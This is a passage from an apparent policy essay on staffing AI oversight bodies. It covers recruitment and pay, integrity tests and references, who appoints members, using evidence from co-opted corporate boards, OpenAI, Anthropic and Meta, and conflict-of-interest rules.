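The experiments in Zambia and Pakistan compared different things, although the first seems to favour an appeal to ambition and the second an appeal to service. The Zambian community poster also invited people to "be a respected leader in your community", and the recruits it attracted cared more about respect and status than the others did. So the less successful message in each country promised local standing. Neither experiment tested that promise on its own, but the pattern is a reason for an AI body to leave prestige out of its advertisement and describe the work and its purpose.

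Better recruitment messages do not always help. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, describes a later experiment with agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone. The paper found that financial incentives and community monitoring mattered, but reported "no good news" on recruitment.

### What an AI body should pay

The Mexican and Ugandan results conflict partly because applicants drew different conclusions from the pay. The Mexican post was an ordinary government job with a fixed salary, and a third more pay made it more attractive. Ugandan women knew little about the promoter's role, which was part charity and part shopkeeping, so a high figure suggested to them that it was mostly shopkeeping. The gap in advertised pay between the leaflets was also very large. The studies also measured success differently, by exam scores in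 Mexico and by two years of work in Uganda.

An AI oversight body is new, so its first advertisements may shape what people think it is for, as the Ugandan leaflets did. But a government would struggle to offer AI engineers enough to make the job look like a get-rich scheme. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has advertised that most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. OpenAI's London company paid its 110 staff £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares in a year, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. The average per person is 16 times the top of the institute's usual range, or between five and six times counting only salaries. Anthropic's staff each cost the company more than $100,000 a month, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*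 (2026).

A salary that means a pay cut for someone in the industry can be a large raise for someone outside it. If a licensing board pays its members either $250,000 or $500,000 a year, an engineer on $1.2 million takes a large pay cut in both cases. A law professor on $180,000 gains $70,000 at the lower salary and $320,000 at the higher one, which could make money the main attraction. The Danish students who cheated most were also the ones drawn to public jobs once those jobs paid clearly more than private ones. Doubling the salary for all members might therefore attract a few more engineers but worse candidates from outside the industry.

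Paying extra only for scarce skills would be more sensible. The AI Security Institute does this by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the civil service salary. One senior research post had a salary of £68,770 and an allowance of at least £56,230. Unequal pay could cause resentment on a board whose members have equal votes, but that seems a smaller problem than having nobody who can understand a technical safety report. Members should receive enough in total to live on comfortably without hoping for a job at a laboratory afterwards, but less than most technical candidates could earn elsewhere.

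### Applications and nominations

Relying on applications favours people confident enough to put themselves forward. In the Essex management experiment, such people were, if anything, slightly worse at the job. Asking others to nominate candidates can reach people who would never apply, but it works only if the nominators know who is good and are willing to name them.

*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) tested both conditions in India. The researchers asked owners of very small businesses to predict which of their peers would profit most from a cash grant, then handed out grants at random. The average business earned a monthly return of 9.4% on the grant, while businesses that peers had placed in the top third earned between 24% and 30%. The owners clearly knew things about one another that a grant-giver would struggle to find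 out. They favoured friends and relatives when their predictions could influence who received money, but paying them for accuracy made them more honest.

Beaman and Magruder found something similar in Kolkata, where they paid people to bring in a worker for a short task. When the fee depended on how well the worker did, people brought more colleagues and fewer relatives, and the most able participants found better workers. In Malawi, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder found that men rarely referred women for a job, although they could find qualified women when the employer asked for them. This matters in AI, where many of the people making referrals would be men.

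Favouritism isn't inevitable. The Zambian selection panels included local residents who knew many of the applicants, yet Ashraf and colleagues found no clear advantage for people with connections to village leaders or health centre staff. The panels saw applicants' exam results, which may have made it harder to justify choosing a friend. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

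An AI body can't easily pay nominators for good choices, because it may take years to find out whether a member was any good. It could ask each nominator to name two people, at least one of whom the nominator has never employed, funded or published with, and to describe a time when each nominee made an unpopular judgment. It could also publish the nominator's name if the candidate gets a seat. Some people would then refuse to nominate anyone, but those who still made nominations would be risking their own reputations.

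AI safety researchers form a small community, and many share employers, funders and opinions. A body that took nominations only from that community could end up with nine honest members who all think alike, and one that relied on the laboratories for nominations would have a similar problem. The body should therefore accept open applications as well as nominations, and the people who mark the tests should not know which route a candidate took.

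### Integrity tests, references and trial decisions

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers use to predict theft, absence and other misconduct. Some ask directly about attitudes to stealing, while others measure traits such as conscientiousness. Psychologists describe a test's accuracy with a correlation, which is 0 if the test is useless and 1 if it predicts perfectly. In 1993 Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled hundreds of results and estimated a correlation of 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, which would make the tests very useful. But much of the evidence came from companies that sold the tests. In 2012 Van Iddekinge and colleagues included only studies that met professional standards and estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.15.

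The tests do better at predicting misconduct, with a correlation of 0.32, but that figure depends heavily on employees' own admissions. The correlation was 0.42 in studies that asked employees what they had done and 0.15 in studies that used employers' records. Records miss a lot of misconduct, which would make the tests look less accurate than they are. But people who lie on the test may also lie about their misconduct, which would make the tests look more accurate.

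Suppose that 100 people apply for a board, that ten of them would abuse a seat, and that the board rejects the 20 with the worst scores. If test scores and the tendency to abuse office both follow bell curves, the results are as follows:

| Correlation | Would-be abusers rejected | Honest people rejected | Would-be abusers among the remaining 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rejecting people at random) | 2.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
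| 0.15 | 2.8 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.32 | 3.8 | 16.2 | 6.2 |

Even the more accurate test leaves most abusers in the pool and rejects about four honest people for each abuser it catches. That may be acceptable when there are plenty of good applicants, but not when only five of them understand how to evaluate an AI model.

Faking weakens these tests further. Birkeland and colleagues found in 2006 that job applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher than other people on conscientiousness, and higher by a similar amount on emotional stability. Exaggeration can change how candidates rank, because dishonest ones have fewer scruples about it and the right answers to a question about bribery are easy to guess. Forced-choice questionnaires, which make people pick between equally flattering statements, reduce the problem without removing it. The dice games from the earlier experiments wouldn't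 help, since hardly anyone would cheat for a few coins in front of an appointments committee.

Former subordinates are a better source, because a manipulative person often behaves well towards superiors and badly towards people who can't fight back. In a 2011 study by Oh, Wang and Mount, ratings of someone's personality by people who knew them predicted job performance better than self-ratings did. The body should choose whom to call, since a candidate will naturally suggest admirers.

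The body should also call several of each finalist's former staff. Imagine that 40% of a bully's former staff would report serious mistreatment if asked, and that 5% of a decent manager's would do so unfairly. One call would expose the bully 40% of the time. If the body called eight people and investigated whenever at least two complained, it would investigate 89% of bullies and 6% of decent managers. The 40% and 5% are invented, and the results hold only if the eight people answer independently, which they may not do if they share a grudge or a loyalty. Calls for 15 finalists would take perhaps 120 hours, which is not long for a body with so much power. Some good candidates have never managed anyone, so the body could call their junior co-authors or students instead.

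None of this measures whether someone can judge a safety case, the document in which a developer argues that its system is safe enough to release. Selecting on decision skill produced by far the best managers in the Essex experiment, and an AI board could design its own test of that skill, which would be harder to fake than good intentions. The board might give each candidate two invented safety cases to assess under supervision, without help from an AI model. One would contain a serious flaw, such as a test that the system could have recognised as a test, and the other would be sound. Candidates who approved both or rejected both would need to explain why, which would help identify people who had made up their minds about AI before reading the evidence.

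### Screening for malevolent traits

A more ambitious proposal is to look for the most dangerous personalities directly. In a 2020 essay, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that people with strong "dark" traits can do immense damage if they gain power. These traits are Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, and they tend to occur together. Althaus and Baumann pointed to Hitler, Stalin and Mao as rulers who seem to have had them. Such people are often drawn to power and good at getting it. Advanced technology, including AI, could make the next such ruler harder to remove.

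Althaus and Baumann knew that existing questionnaires are easy to fake, so they proposed research into measures that resist manipulation, such as reports from people who know the candidate or physical measures like brain imaging. These could eventually be used on people seeking very powerful positions, such as head of government or chief executive. It would also make sense to use them on candidates for a board that can stop the release of an AI system, but no such test is accurate enough for that yet.

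Even a good test can flag mostly innocent people when malevolence is rare. Suppose one candidate in 100 is malevolent, and a test catches 80% of malevolent candidates while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 candidates, it would flag eight malevolent people and about 50 others, so about six in every seven people flagged would be innocent. Automatically rejecting everyone flagged would be unfair to the innocent people. It might also deprive the board of useful members, since a blunt person who doesn't mind being disliked may score badly on agreeableness but be well suited to refusing a powerful company. A flag could reasonably lead to more reference calls instead.

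Whoever runs the test also gains power over who gets a seat. A government could use it to exclude critics and justify the decision with a scientific label. Soviet psychiatrists did something close to this when they diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". A leaked result could be used for blackmail or ruin someone who had done nothing wrong. Abuse would be harder if an outside body ran the test, marked it without knowing the candidates' names and heard appeals. These safeguards would not help much if the same government appointed that body.

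The tests may also be biased. Much of the research on psychopathy was done on prisoners, who differ from AI experts in many ways besides personality. Men score higher than women on most dark traits, and a test that relies on facial expressions or emotional reactions could give misleading results for autistic people or people from other cultures. In the United States, disability law also forbids most employers to carry out medical examinations before making a job offer. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that a well-known personality test counted as a medical examination because it could reveal mental illness.

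For now, the useful part of the proposal is its attention to how candidates have treated people under them. Calling former staff and searching court and disciplinary records can uncover a history of cruelty or fraud without a diagnosis, and a candidate can answer a specific allegation far more easily than a bad test score.

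## Who should choose the members

Good candidates do little for an oversight body if the appointer prefers bad ones. The organisation under review is probably the most dangerous appointer, because it gains the most from gentle oversight. Company boards provide the best evidence of what happens when people choose their own overseers. Directors are supposed to supervise a chief executive who often had a say in their appointment, and researchers have records on thousands of boards.

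### When chief executives choose their supervisors

A board hires the chief executive, sets his or her pay and dismisses one who does badly. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, tested whether directors do this less well when they joined under the person they supervise. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, between 1996 and 2010. For each company they calculated

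co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

A co-opted director, meaning one who joined the board after the current chief executive took office, may be honest, but the chief executive probably influenced the appointment. On average, 47% of a board's directors were co-opted.

Companies are usually more likely to dismiss a chief executive after their shares have done badly. This link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above average (about three extra co-opted directors on a board of ten), and it nearly vanished when the whole board was co-opted. The same increase in co-option went with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year, and the pay was no more closely tied to performance. Companies with more co-opted boards also invested slightly more, but this result appeared only when each company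 was followed over time, not when companies were compared within an industry.

Stock exchanges treat directors as independent if they have no job or significant business with the company. About 69% of the directors studied met that kind of standard, but only half of those had joined before the chief executive. Independent directors who joined before the chief executive were associated with stricter supervision. Those who joined later were associated with weaker supervision, much like directors who were not independent. The overall share of independent directors on a board explained very little of the difference in supervision.

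Some of this has an innocent explanation. Successful chief executives keep their jobs longer, which gives them more time to fill the board, and they may also need less watching. Coles and colleagues allowed for this by removing the part of co-option that length of service could explain, and their main results held. A more serious weakness is that they had to guess which departures were dismissals. They counted every departure before age 60 as a dismissal, which must include some chief executives who left willingly, so the two-thirds figure is less exact than it looks.

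A change in the rules allowed a better test. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added new directors while the existing chief executive was in office, so co-option rose for reasons that had little to do with company performance. The results were broadly the same. Requiring independent directors at an AI company therefore might not make it safer. If the chief executive still influences the choice, the rule can bring in more people who owe their seats to the person they are supposed to supervise.

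Chief executives can influence who joins their boards through the nominating committee, the group of directors that proposes new ones. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied companies where the chief executive sat on this committee or where no such committee existed. These companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. When they did appoint an independent director, the share price reacted less favourably than at other companies, which suggests that investors doubted the director's independence. Shivdasani and Yermack noted in the working paper that the independent directors these companies chose were also more likely to sit on many other boards, and so had less time for this one. Badly run companies may both let the chief executive onto the committee and choose poor directors for other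 reasons, so these comparisons don't prove that the chief executive's involvement caused the differences.

There is rarely a record of what directors thought of a company before they joined its board. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) studied an exception, stock market analysts who later became independent directors of companies they had covered. Of the recommendations these analysts had made, 82% were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 57% for other analysts. They had also been worse analysts than their peers. Former analysts are a small and unusual group of directors, but nothing in the rules on independence would have excluded them, and companies could find favorable directors by reading their past recommendations, without having to bribe anyone.

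An AI company could easily fill an oversight body with people who already favor it. Most people qualified to judge its systems have published papers, posts or interviews that show how much they worry about AI and what they think of the company. If the company picks the most sympathetic fifth, all of them may pass a conflict-of-interest check and give honest opinions, but the company will still have chosen the answer in advance. An independent appointer should read the same record and check whether each candidate has ever publicly disagreed with the company.

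Whoever draws up the shortlist also has a good deal of power, and outsiders often can't tell who drew it up. An American rule requires companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director, but *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) found that this information was missing for 74% of them. Of the rest, search firms had recommended 44%, existing independent directors 30%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%. Search firms may not be neutral, because the company pays them and may hire them again.

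Some research finds advantages in a friendly board. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reported that companies with more co-opted directors were more innovative, apparently because managers who felt secure could take risks. A chief executive may also tell friendly directors more. But *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* found that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt rules for recovering pay from executives, especially at companies more likely to need them. A newer study, summarised in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), linked co-opted directors to takeover defences, which also protect managers. A review, *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, lists findings on both sides.

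The disagreement matters less for an oversight body than for a company. Company directors both advise the management and check it, so better advice may justify some loss of scrutiny. A licensing board exists to check developers, not to make them more innovative. Its members do need information from developers, but a board with legal powers can demand documents rather than having to earn them by being friendly.

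### How the AI companies fill their own bodies

Between November 2023 and March 2024, co-option on OpenAI's board rose from 17% to 71% on the measure that Coles and colleagues used, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. In November the board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, two other co-founders and three outsiders. Only one of them, Helen Toner, had joined since Altman became chief executive in 2019. On 17 November four members, including Toner, dismissed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. By March the board had seven members, five of whom had joined after 2019.

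The comparison makes the theory look slightly stronger than it is. The directors who left had negotiated over their replacements, so Altman did not simply choose the new board, and a law firm's review for that board concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. One company also doesn't prove much. But the episode exposed a different weakness. Although the directors formally chose their own successors and answered to nobody, the staff and the main investor could make the company worthless by leaving, which gave them a say in who sat on the board. A government licensing board would not have that problem, because a developer's staff can't close it down by resigning.

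OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the company made Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, the chair and said the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were met. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which also gained the right to appoint and remove all the directors of the commercial company. At the time, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's directors were therefore mostly supervising themselves, which made their power over the board a weaker check than if different people had run the two organizations.

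Anthropic went further in separating the appointer from the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The co-option measure doesn't capture this separation, because Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began and every outside director therefore joined after him.

The trust has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the trustees. Anthropic's board selected the first five in 2023. Since then the existing trustees have chosen new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company puts it. A company's opinion of a candidate can be useful, and consultation is not a veto. But even mild influence over each choice can change who controls the trust, without any single decision looking improper. Suppose half of all suitable candidates are sceptical of the company, and the trustees drop one sceptic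 in three after the company raises doubts but never drop anyone else. Sceptics would then get 40% of the appointments instead of half, and their chance of holding at least three of the five seats would fall from 50% to 32%.

A group that picks its own successors can also drift from its purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The original five included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. None of the four in office in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Respected outsiders may stand up to a company better than specialists who might want to work there, but they would find it harder to notice what a safety report had left out.

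An appointer can weaken a board by doing nothing. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to loops. For those months the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, because it had elected only three of the six remaining directors. The chief executive could break most ties.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that, after the planned public share sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes for the directors whom the trust does not elect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders would between them choose the entire board, while the trustees would have no authority over daily management. Because the trust controls most of the seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement for an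 independent nominating committee. Reuters reported in the KSL article that the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. This comes close to the arrangement that Shivdasani and Yermack associated with weaker appointments. It should do less harm here as long as the trustees decide independently how to fill their four seats.

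Shareholders may be able to change these arrangements. According to an account published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' agreement, and the majority required would grow over time. The account presented this as a failsafe against trustees who misuse their power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the trust's independence while the details were secret. Both have a point. Trustees whom nobody can correct would be dangerous too, but the people best placed to use this failsafe have the most money at stake.

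Meta's Oversight Board is the oldest of these experiments. It reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and does not license AI models. In 2020 Meta chose the four co-chairs, then picked the other original members with them. The board now proposes its own new members and a separate trust appoints them. Meta pays all the board's costs through the trust, so it can't punish a decision by cutting a member's salary. Members have overturned Meta's decisions in most of the cases they have taken, and in April 2025 they criticised the company for rushing out major changes to its hate speech rules. A company can evidently choose overseers who will contradict it. It is less clear that it would do so if a contradiction cost billions of dollars, since restoring or deleting a post costs Meta almost nothing.

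On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board argued in an open letter to the people building AI that AI requires independent oversight, but that the oversight has to be designed right (*Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*, 2026). Few people have more experience than the board's members of working inside a company's own oversight body, but they also have an interest in seeing similar institutions spread.

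Most AI companies have much less than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20%, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The paper described independent oversight as "largely absent". The scores are based on written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its policy promises.

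### Who appoints the public bodies

Governments and international organisations appoint the members of the other AI bodies. For the UN's scientific panel, the Secretary-General made an open call, received more than 2,600 applications and proposed a list of 40 people. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An assembly of almost 200 countries can't interview candidates, so the Secretary-General's office made the real selection.

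The European Union has a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The European Commission selects them, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. The Commission therefore decides whether to reappoint experts who criticise the Office as too timid. In Ireland, the government appointed the chairwoman and board of a new national AI Office in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The office will coordinate how the country applies the EU's rules.

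| Body | Who appoints | Term | Who can remove a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's company board | The OpenAI Foundation | Until the Foundation replaces them | The Foundation, at any time |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, from among its members | At that board's discretion | The Foundation's board |
| Majority of Anthropic's board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Three years, staggered, once most co-founders have gone | The trust |
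| Anthropic's trustees | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | One year | The other trustees can decline to re-elect; other routes unclear |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A separate trust, on the board's proposal | Three years, up to three times | The trust, for breaking the code of conduct |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three years | Unclear |
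| EU scientific panel | The European Commission, after an open call | Two years, renewable | The Commission, if a member no longer meets the conditions |
| Ireland's AI Office | The government | Usually three to five years on Irish state boards | Usually the government or a minister, for stated reasons |

No AI company has a formal vote on who sits on the last three bodies. That removes the most obvious danger, but politicians and officials choose instead, and they have their own reasons for preferring some candidates. The AI bodies are too new to show how this works out. Courts and committees that oversee intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem for decades. They supervise powerful organisations and work with secret information, and few outsiders can check what they do.

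### A chief justice, a prime minister and a parliament

In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 judges from among serving federal district judges, without public applications or anyone else's approval. This keeps out lobbyists, campaigners and most people who want attention, because every candidate already has a job for life and has been confirmed by the Senate. An AI developer would find it hard to get a friend onto a body chosen this way.

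The weakness of letting one official choose is that that official's preferences decide the whole membership. Charlie Savage reported in The New York Times in July 2013 that Chief Justice John Roberts had assigned all 11 judges then serving on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and that Republican presidents had first appointed ten of them to the bench. If Roberts had drawn names at random from a bench split evenly between the parties, he would have got ten or more Republican appointees about six times in 1,000. Half the judges he had picked for the court had once worked for the executive branch, whose requests the court reviews, compared with 39% of those his two predecessors had picked. Roberts may have been looking for experience of national security, which former prosecutors are more likely to have. But he did not have to explain his choices, so nobody could tell whether he was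 applying a sensible criterion or a bias. A single official choosing an AI board might similarly favour people with "relevant experience", most of whom would have gained it at an AI company.

In Britain, the prime minister nominates the nine members of the Intelligence and Security Committee after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament then votes on the names. The members elect their own chair. After the December 2019 election, Boris Johnson's government took seven months to set up a new committee. It expected the members, five of whom were Conservatives, to elect the former transport secretary Chris Grayling as chair. Julian Lewis, a Conservative who had already served on the committee and chaired the defence committee, stood against him and won with the votes of the four opposition members and his own. His party expelled him from its parliamentary group the same day.

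A week later the committee published a report on Russian interference. The previous committee had finished it before the election, but Johnson had not cleared it for release in time. A head of government will tend to nominate loyal people and keep out known critics, and may also gain from appointing nobody, as Johnson did for those seven months. Johnson's plan failed because the members chose their own chair and one of them, Lewis, was willing to lose his standing in his party. An AI board could easily copy the rule that members elect the chair, but relying on having a member like Lewis would be much riskier.

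In Germany, the parliamentary majority decides who sits on the intelligence oversight panel. The Bundestag elects each panel member individually, and a candidate needs the votes of more than half of all Bundestag members. In June 2025 it rejected Heidi Reichinnek, a leader of the socialist Left party, and both nominees of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Together the two parties held about a third of the seats in parliament but had nobody on the panel. In 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court had already accepted the exclusion of the Greens from a small committee that approved the intelligence services' budgets.

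A majority vote can keep out people who might misuse secrets, and the domestic intelligence service had classified the AfD as extremist almost eight weeks earlier. It can also keep out the people who would ask the governing parties the most unwelcome questions. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, and a majority may have both. Candidates do well if the large parties find them acceptable. A governing majority that wanted rapid growth could reject every nominee to an AI body who had ever called for a pause, and give security as the reason.

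Requiring a two-thirds vote would force the government to find candidates whom some of the opposition can accept. Germany elects its constitutional court judges this way. In July 2025 one of these elections collapsed after Christian Democrats turned against Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor, partly over her views on abortion, and she later withdrew. An AI expert who has written frankly about the risk of human extinction, or has dismissed it, would be an easy target for similar opposition. A high threshold therefore favours people who have never said anything controversial, which excludes many who know AI well.

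### Dividing the seats between appointers

Each of these appointers can fail on its own. An alternative is to have several appointers each fill some of the seats. Italy does this for its constitutional court, where the president, parliament and the senior courts each choose five of the 15 judges. A party that wins an election gains influence over parliament's five, but it can't pack the court.

Dividing appointments among several appointers can lower the chance that a narrow interest controls a board. Suppose that any appointer has a 20% chance of favouring candidates who will serve a narrow interest. If one appointer fills all nine seats on a licensing board, there is a 20% chance that the whole board is compromised. If three appointers fill three seats each, and they go wrong independently of one another, a narrow interest controls a majority only if at least two of them go wrong, which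 has a chance of about 10%.

But the chance that at least one of the three fails is 49%. Three compromised members can't approve a dangerous model if the other six vote against it, but any one of them can pass a rival's secrets to a friend. Dividing the appointments therefore protects votes better than it protects information. A board with several appointers needs stricter rules on who can see which information, and someone other than the appointer should run the background checks.

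The benefit also depends on the appointers being independent of each other. If the president, the speaker of parliament and the minister for technology all belong to the same party, they may all fail together, and the risk goes back towards 20%. It is better to combine appointers who got their own positions in different ways, such as a legislature, senior judges and a national academy of sciences. An academy might favour eminent professors and overlook a brilliant 30-year-old engineer, and many of its members may take research money from AI companies. Judges would know little about AI. But a board can survive several different biases more easily than one that all its members share.

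When appointments are divided, each appointer may also treat its seats as property and send a loyal representative, assuming the others will do the same. Appointers can also fail to agree among themselves. Italy's parliament took more than a year to fill one vacancy on the constitutional court, and by the time it elected four judges in February 2025, the court was down to 11, the minimum it needs to sit. A developer who wanted weak oversight would welcome an AI board in that position, and a developer's rival would too if the board could not issue licences without a quorum.

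A deadline with a fallback would prevent most of this. If an appointer has not filled a seat within, say, 90 days, the choice could pass to another appointer. An appointer that dislikes the other's likely choice then has a strong reason to act in time. The same rule would have put pressure on Anthropic's trust to fill its empty seat on the company's board, if the choice passed to someone outside the company.

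The companies should still be able to contribute what they know. Their engineers may have worked with a candidate for years and know that he exaggerates his results, or that she was the only person to object to a bad decision. The Indian business owners in the grant experiment had similar knowledge of their peers, but they distorted their reports when it helped a friend, and companies might do the same. A company could therefore submit written evidence about a candidate, who could reply, and the appointer would have to publish both after the appointment, except for anything confidential. The company should not see the shortlist before the public does, because a private comment at that stage is hard to trace and can end a candidacy.

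## Conflict-of-interest rules and limits on later jobs

Even an independent appointer may choose someone who owns shares in an AI company, runs a laboratory funded by its grants or hopes to work there next year. Conflict-of-interest rules address such ties, but stricter rules tend to exclude expertise along with bias, because many of the people who understand advanced AI best learned about it at the companies that build it.

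| Rule | What it stops | What it costs in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: members declare their ties | Ties too embarrassing to admit | Very little |
| Recusal: a member with an interest takes no part in the decision | Votes on a member's own interests | The person who knows the company best may miss the decision |
| Divestment: members sell their shares | Profit from a vote or from secret information | Founders and early employees may refuse to serve |
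| A bar on recent industry employees | Loyalty to an old employer | People with current technical knowledge |
| A cap on industry members | An industry majority | Little, if a few seats remain |
| A cooling-off period: members may not take certain jobs for a set time after leaving | Favours for a future employer | Mid-career people who need to go back to the industry |

### Shares, grants, friendships and beliefs

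A board member who owns shares in an AI developer makes or loses money from the board's decisions about that company. Suppose the shares are worth $10 million and a licence for the company's next model would raise their value by 2%. The member would gain $200,000 if the board granted the licence, which is 80% of a $250,000 annual board salary.

Grants usually pay for staff and computers rather than enriching the recipient, but a professor who loses one may have to dismiss people. Grants are also harder to trace, because the money may come from a foundation whose donors made their fortunes in AI. Friends may not think of their friendship as an interest. Some people have no financial or personal ties but made up their minds years ago. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, which examined the expert committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treated this "intellectual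 bias" as a separate problem from money.

Critics often don't distinguish between these ties. The Citizens (2023), a British campaign group, objected to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano advising a government AI taskforce. It said it was unclear whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, his former employer. It added that he had been a technical adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million, and that he was deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

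Each complaint would need a different remedy. If Christiano owned shares, he could sell them. To address the old grant, he could stay out of decisions about OpenAI. Neither step would address the complaint about his beliefs, and a rule against effective altruists would shut out many of the people who have studied how AI might cause a catastrophe.

### Disclosure and the dispute over the UN panel

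Disclosure rules are easy to adopt and exclude almost nobody, so most bodies start with them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel, requires candidates to declare every financial, professional and personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members to keep their declarations up to date. It also allows no more than two members from any one organisation and calls for donations to be public. It contains no rule on recusal or on selling shares, and it left the panel to write its own procedures. Four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

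UN officials seem to have done more than the resolution required. According to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), they assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on recusal where necessary. But outsiders had no way to check this. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the report the panel published in July contained no declarations from individual members. The panel's report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The UN's climate panel keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

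This secrecy made it hard for the panel to answer Ahmed's allegations in September about its ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's general position, set out in its *FAQ* before the dispute, is that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial.

Funding ties like these can be trivial or serious. A donor who gave money to OpenAI ten years ago and now pays 2% of a member's research budget has little influence over that member, but one who still owns shares in an AI company and pays for most of the member's laboratory has a lot. Without public declarations, outsiders can't tell which ties are serious, so accusations are hard to prove or rebut. Tucker and colleagues said that the missing declarations were not evidence of capture.

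The critics had ties of their own. Tech Policy Press, which published the July article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, and Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Both facts appeared with the article, so readers could take them into account.

Disclosure also depends on asking the right questions. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives as well as scientists. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of the 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11% of meetings, the maker of the drug under review was one of the funders. Many representatives did not mention their groups at the meeting.

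Some may not have realised that they should disclose these ties. The FDA's disclosure form covers them under the heading "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form and has no explicit question about organisations. The agency can grant waivers that let people with this kind of tie take part, and does so at 27% of meetings, but it has never published them. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the money changed anyone's vote, so the harm is uncertain. An AI body could avoid this gap by asking candidates to name the main funders of every organisation they work for or help to run.

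Declaring an interest can make people behave worse. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive inflated their advice more than those who did not, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure is therefore safer when someone can act on it, for example by removing the conflicted member from the case.

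### Recusal and the votes of FDA advisers

The FDA asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs, and drug companies have paid many of those experts. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Pham-Kanter, the Kanter of the 2026 study, compared the experts' votes with their declared interests. Her data covered almost 16,000 votes from about 380 meetings over 15 years, according to *The Milbank Quarterly* (2016), which published the paper.

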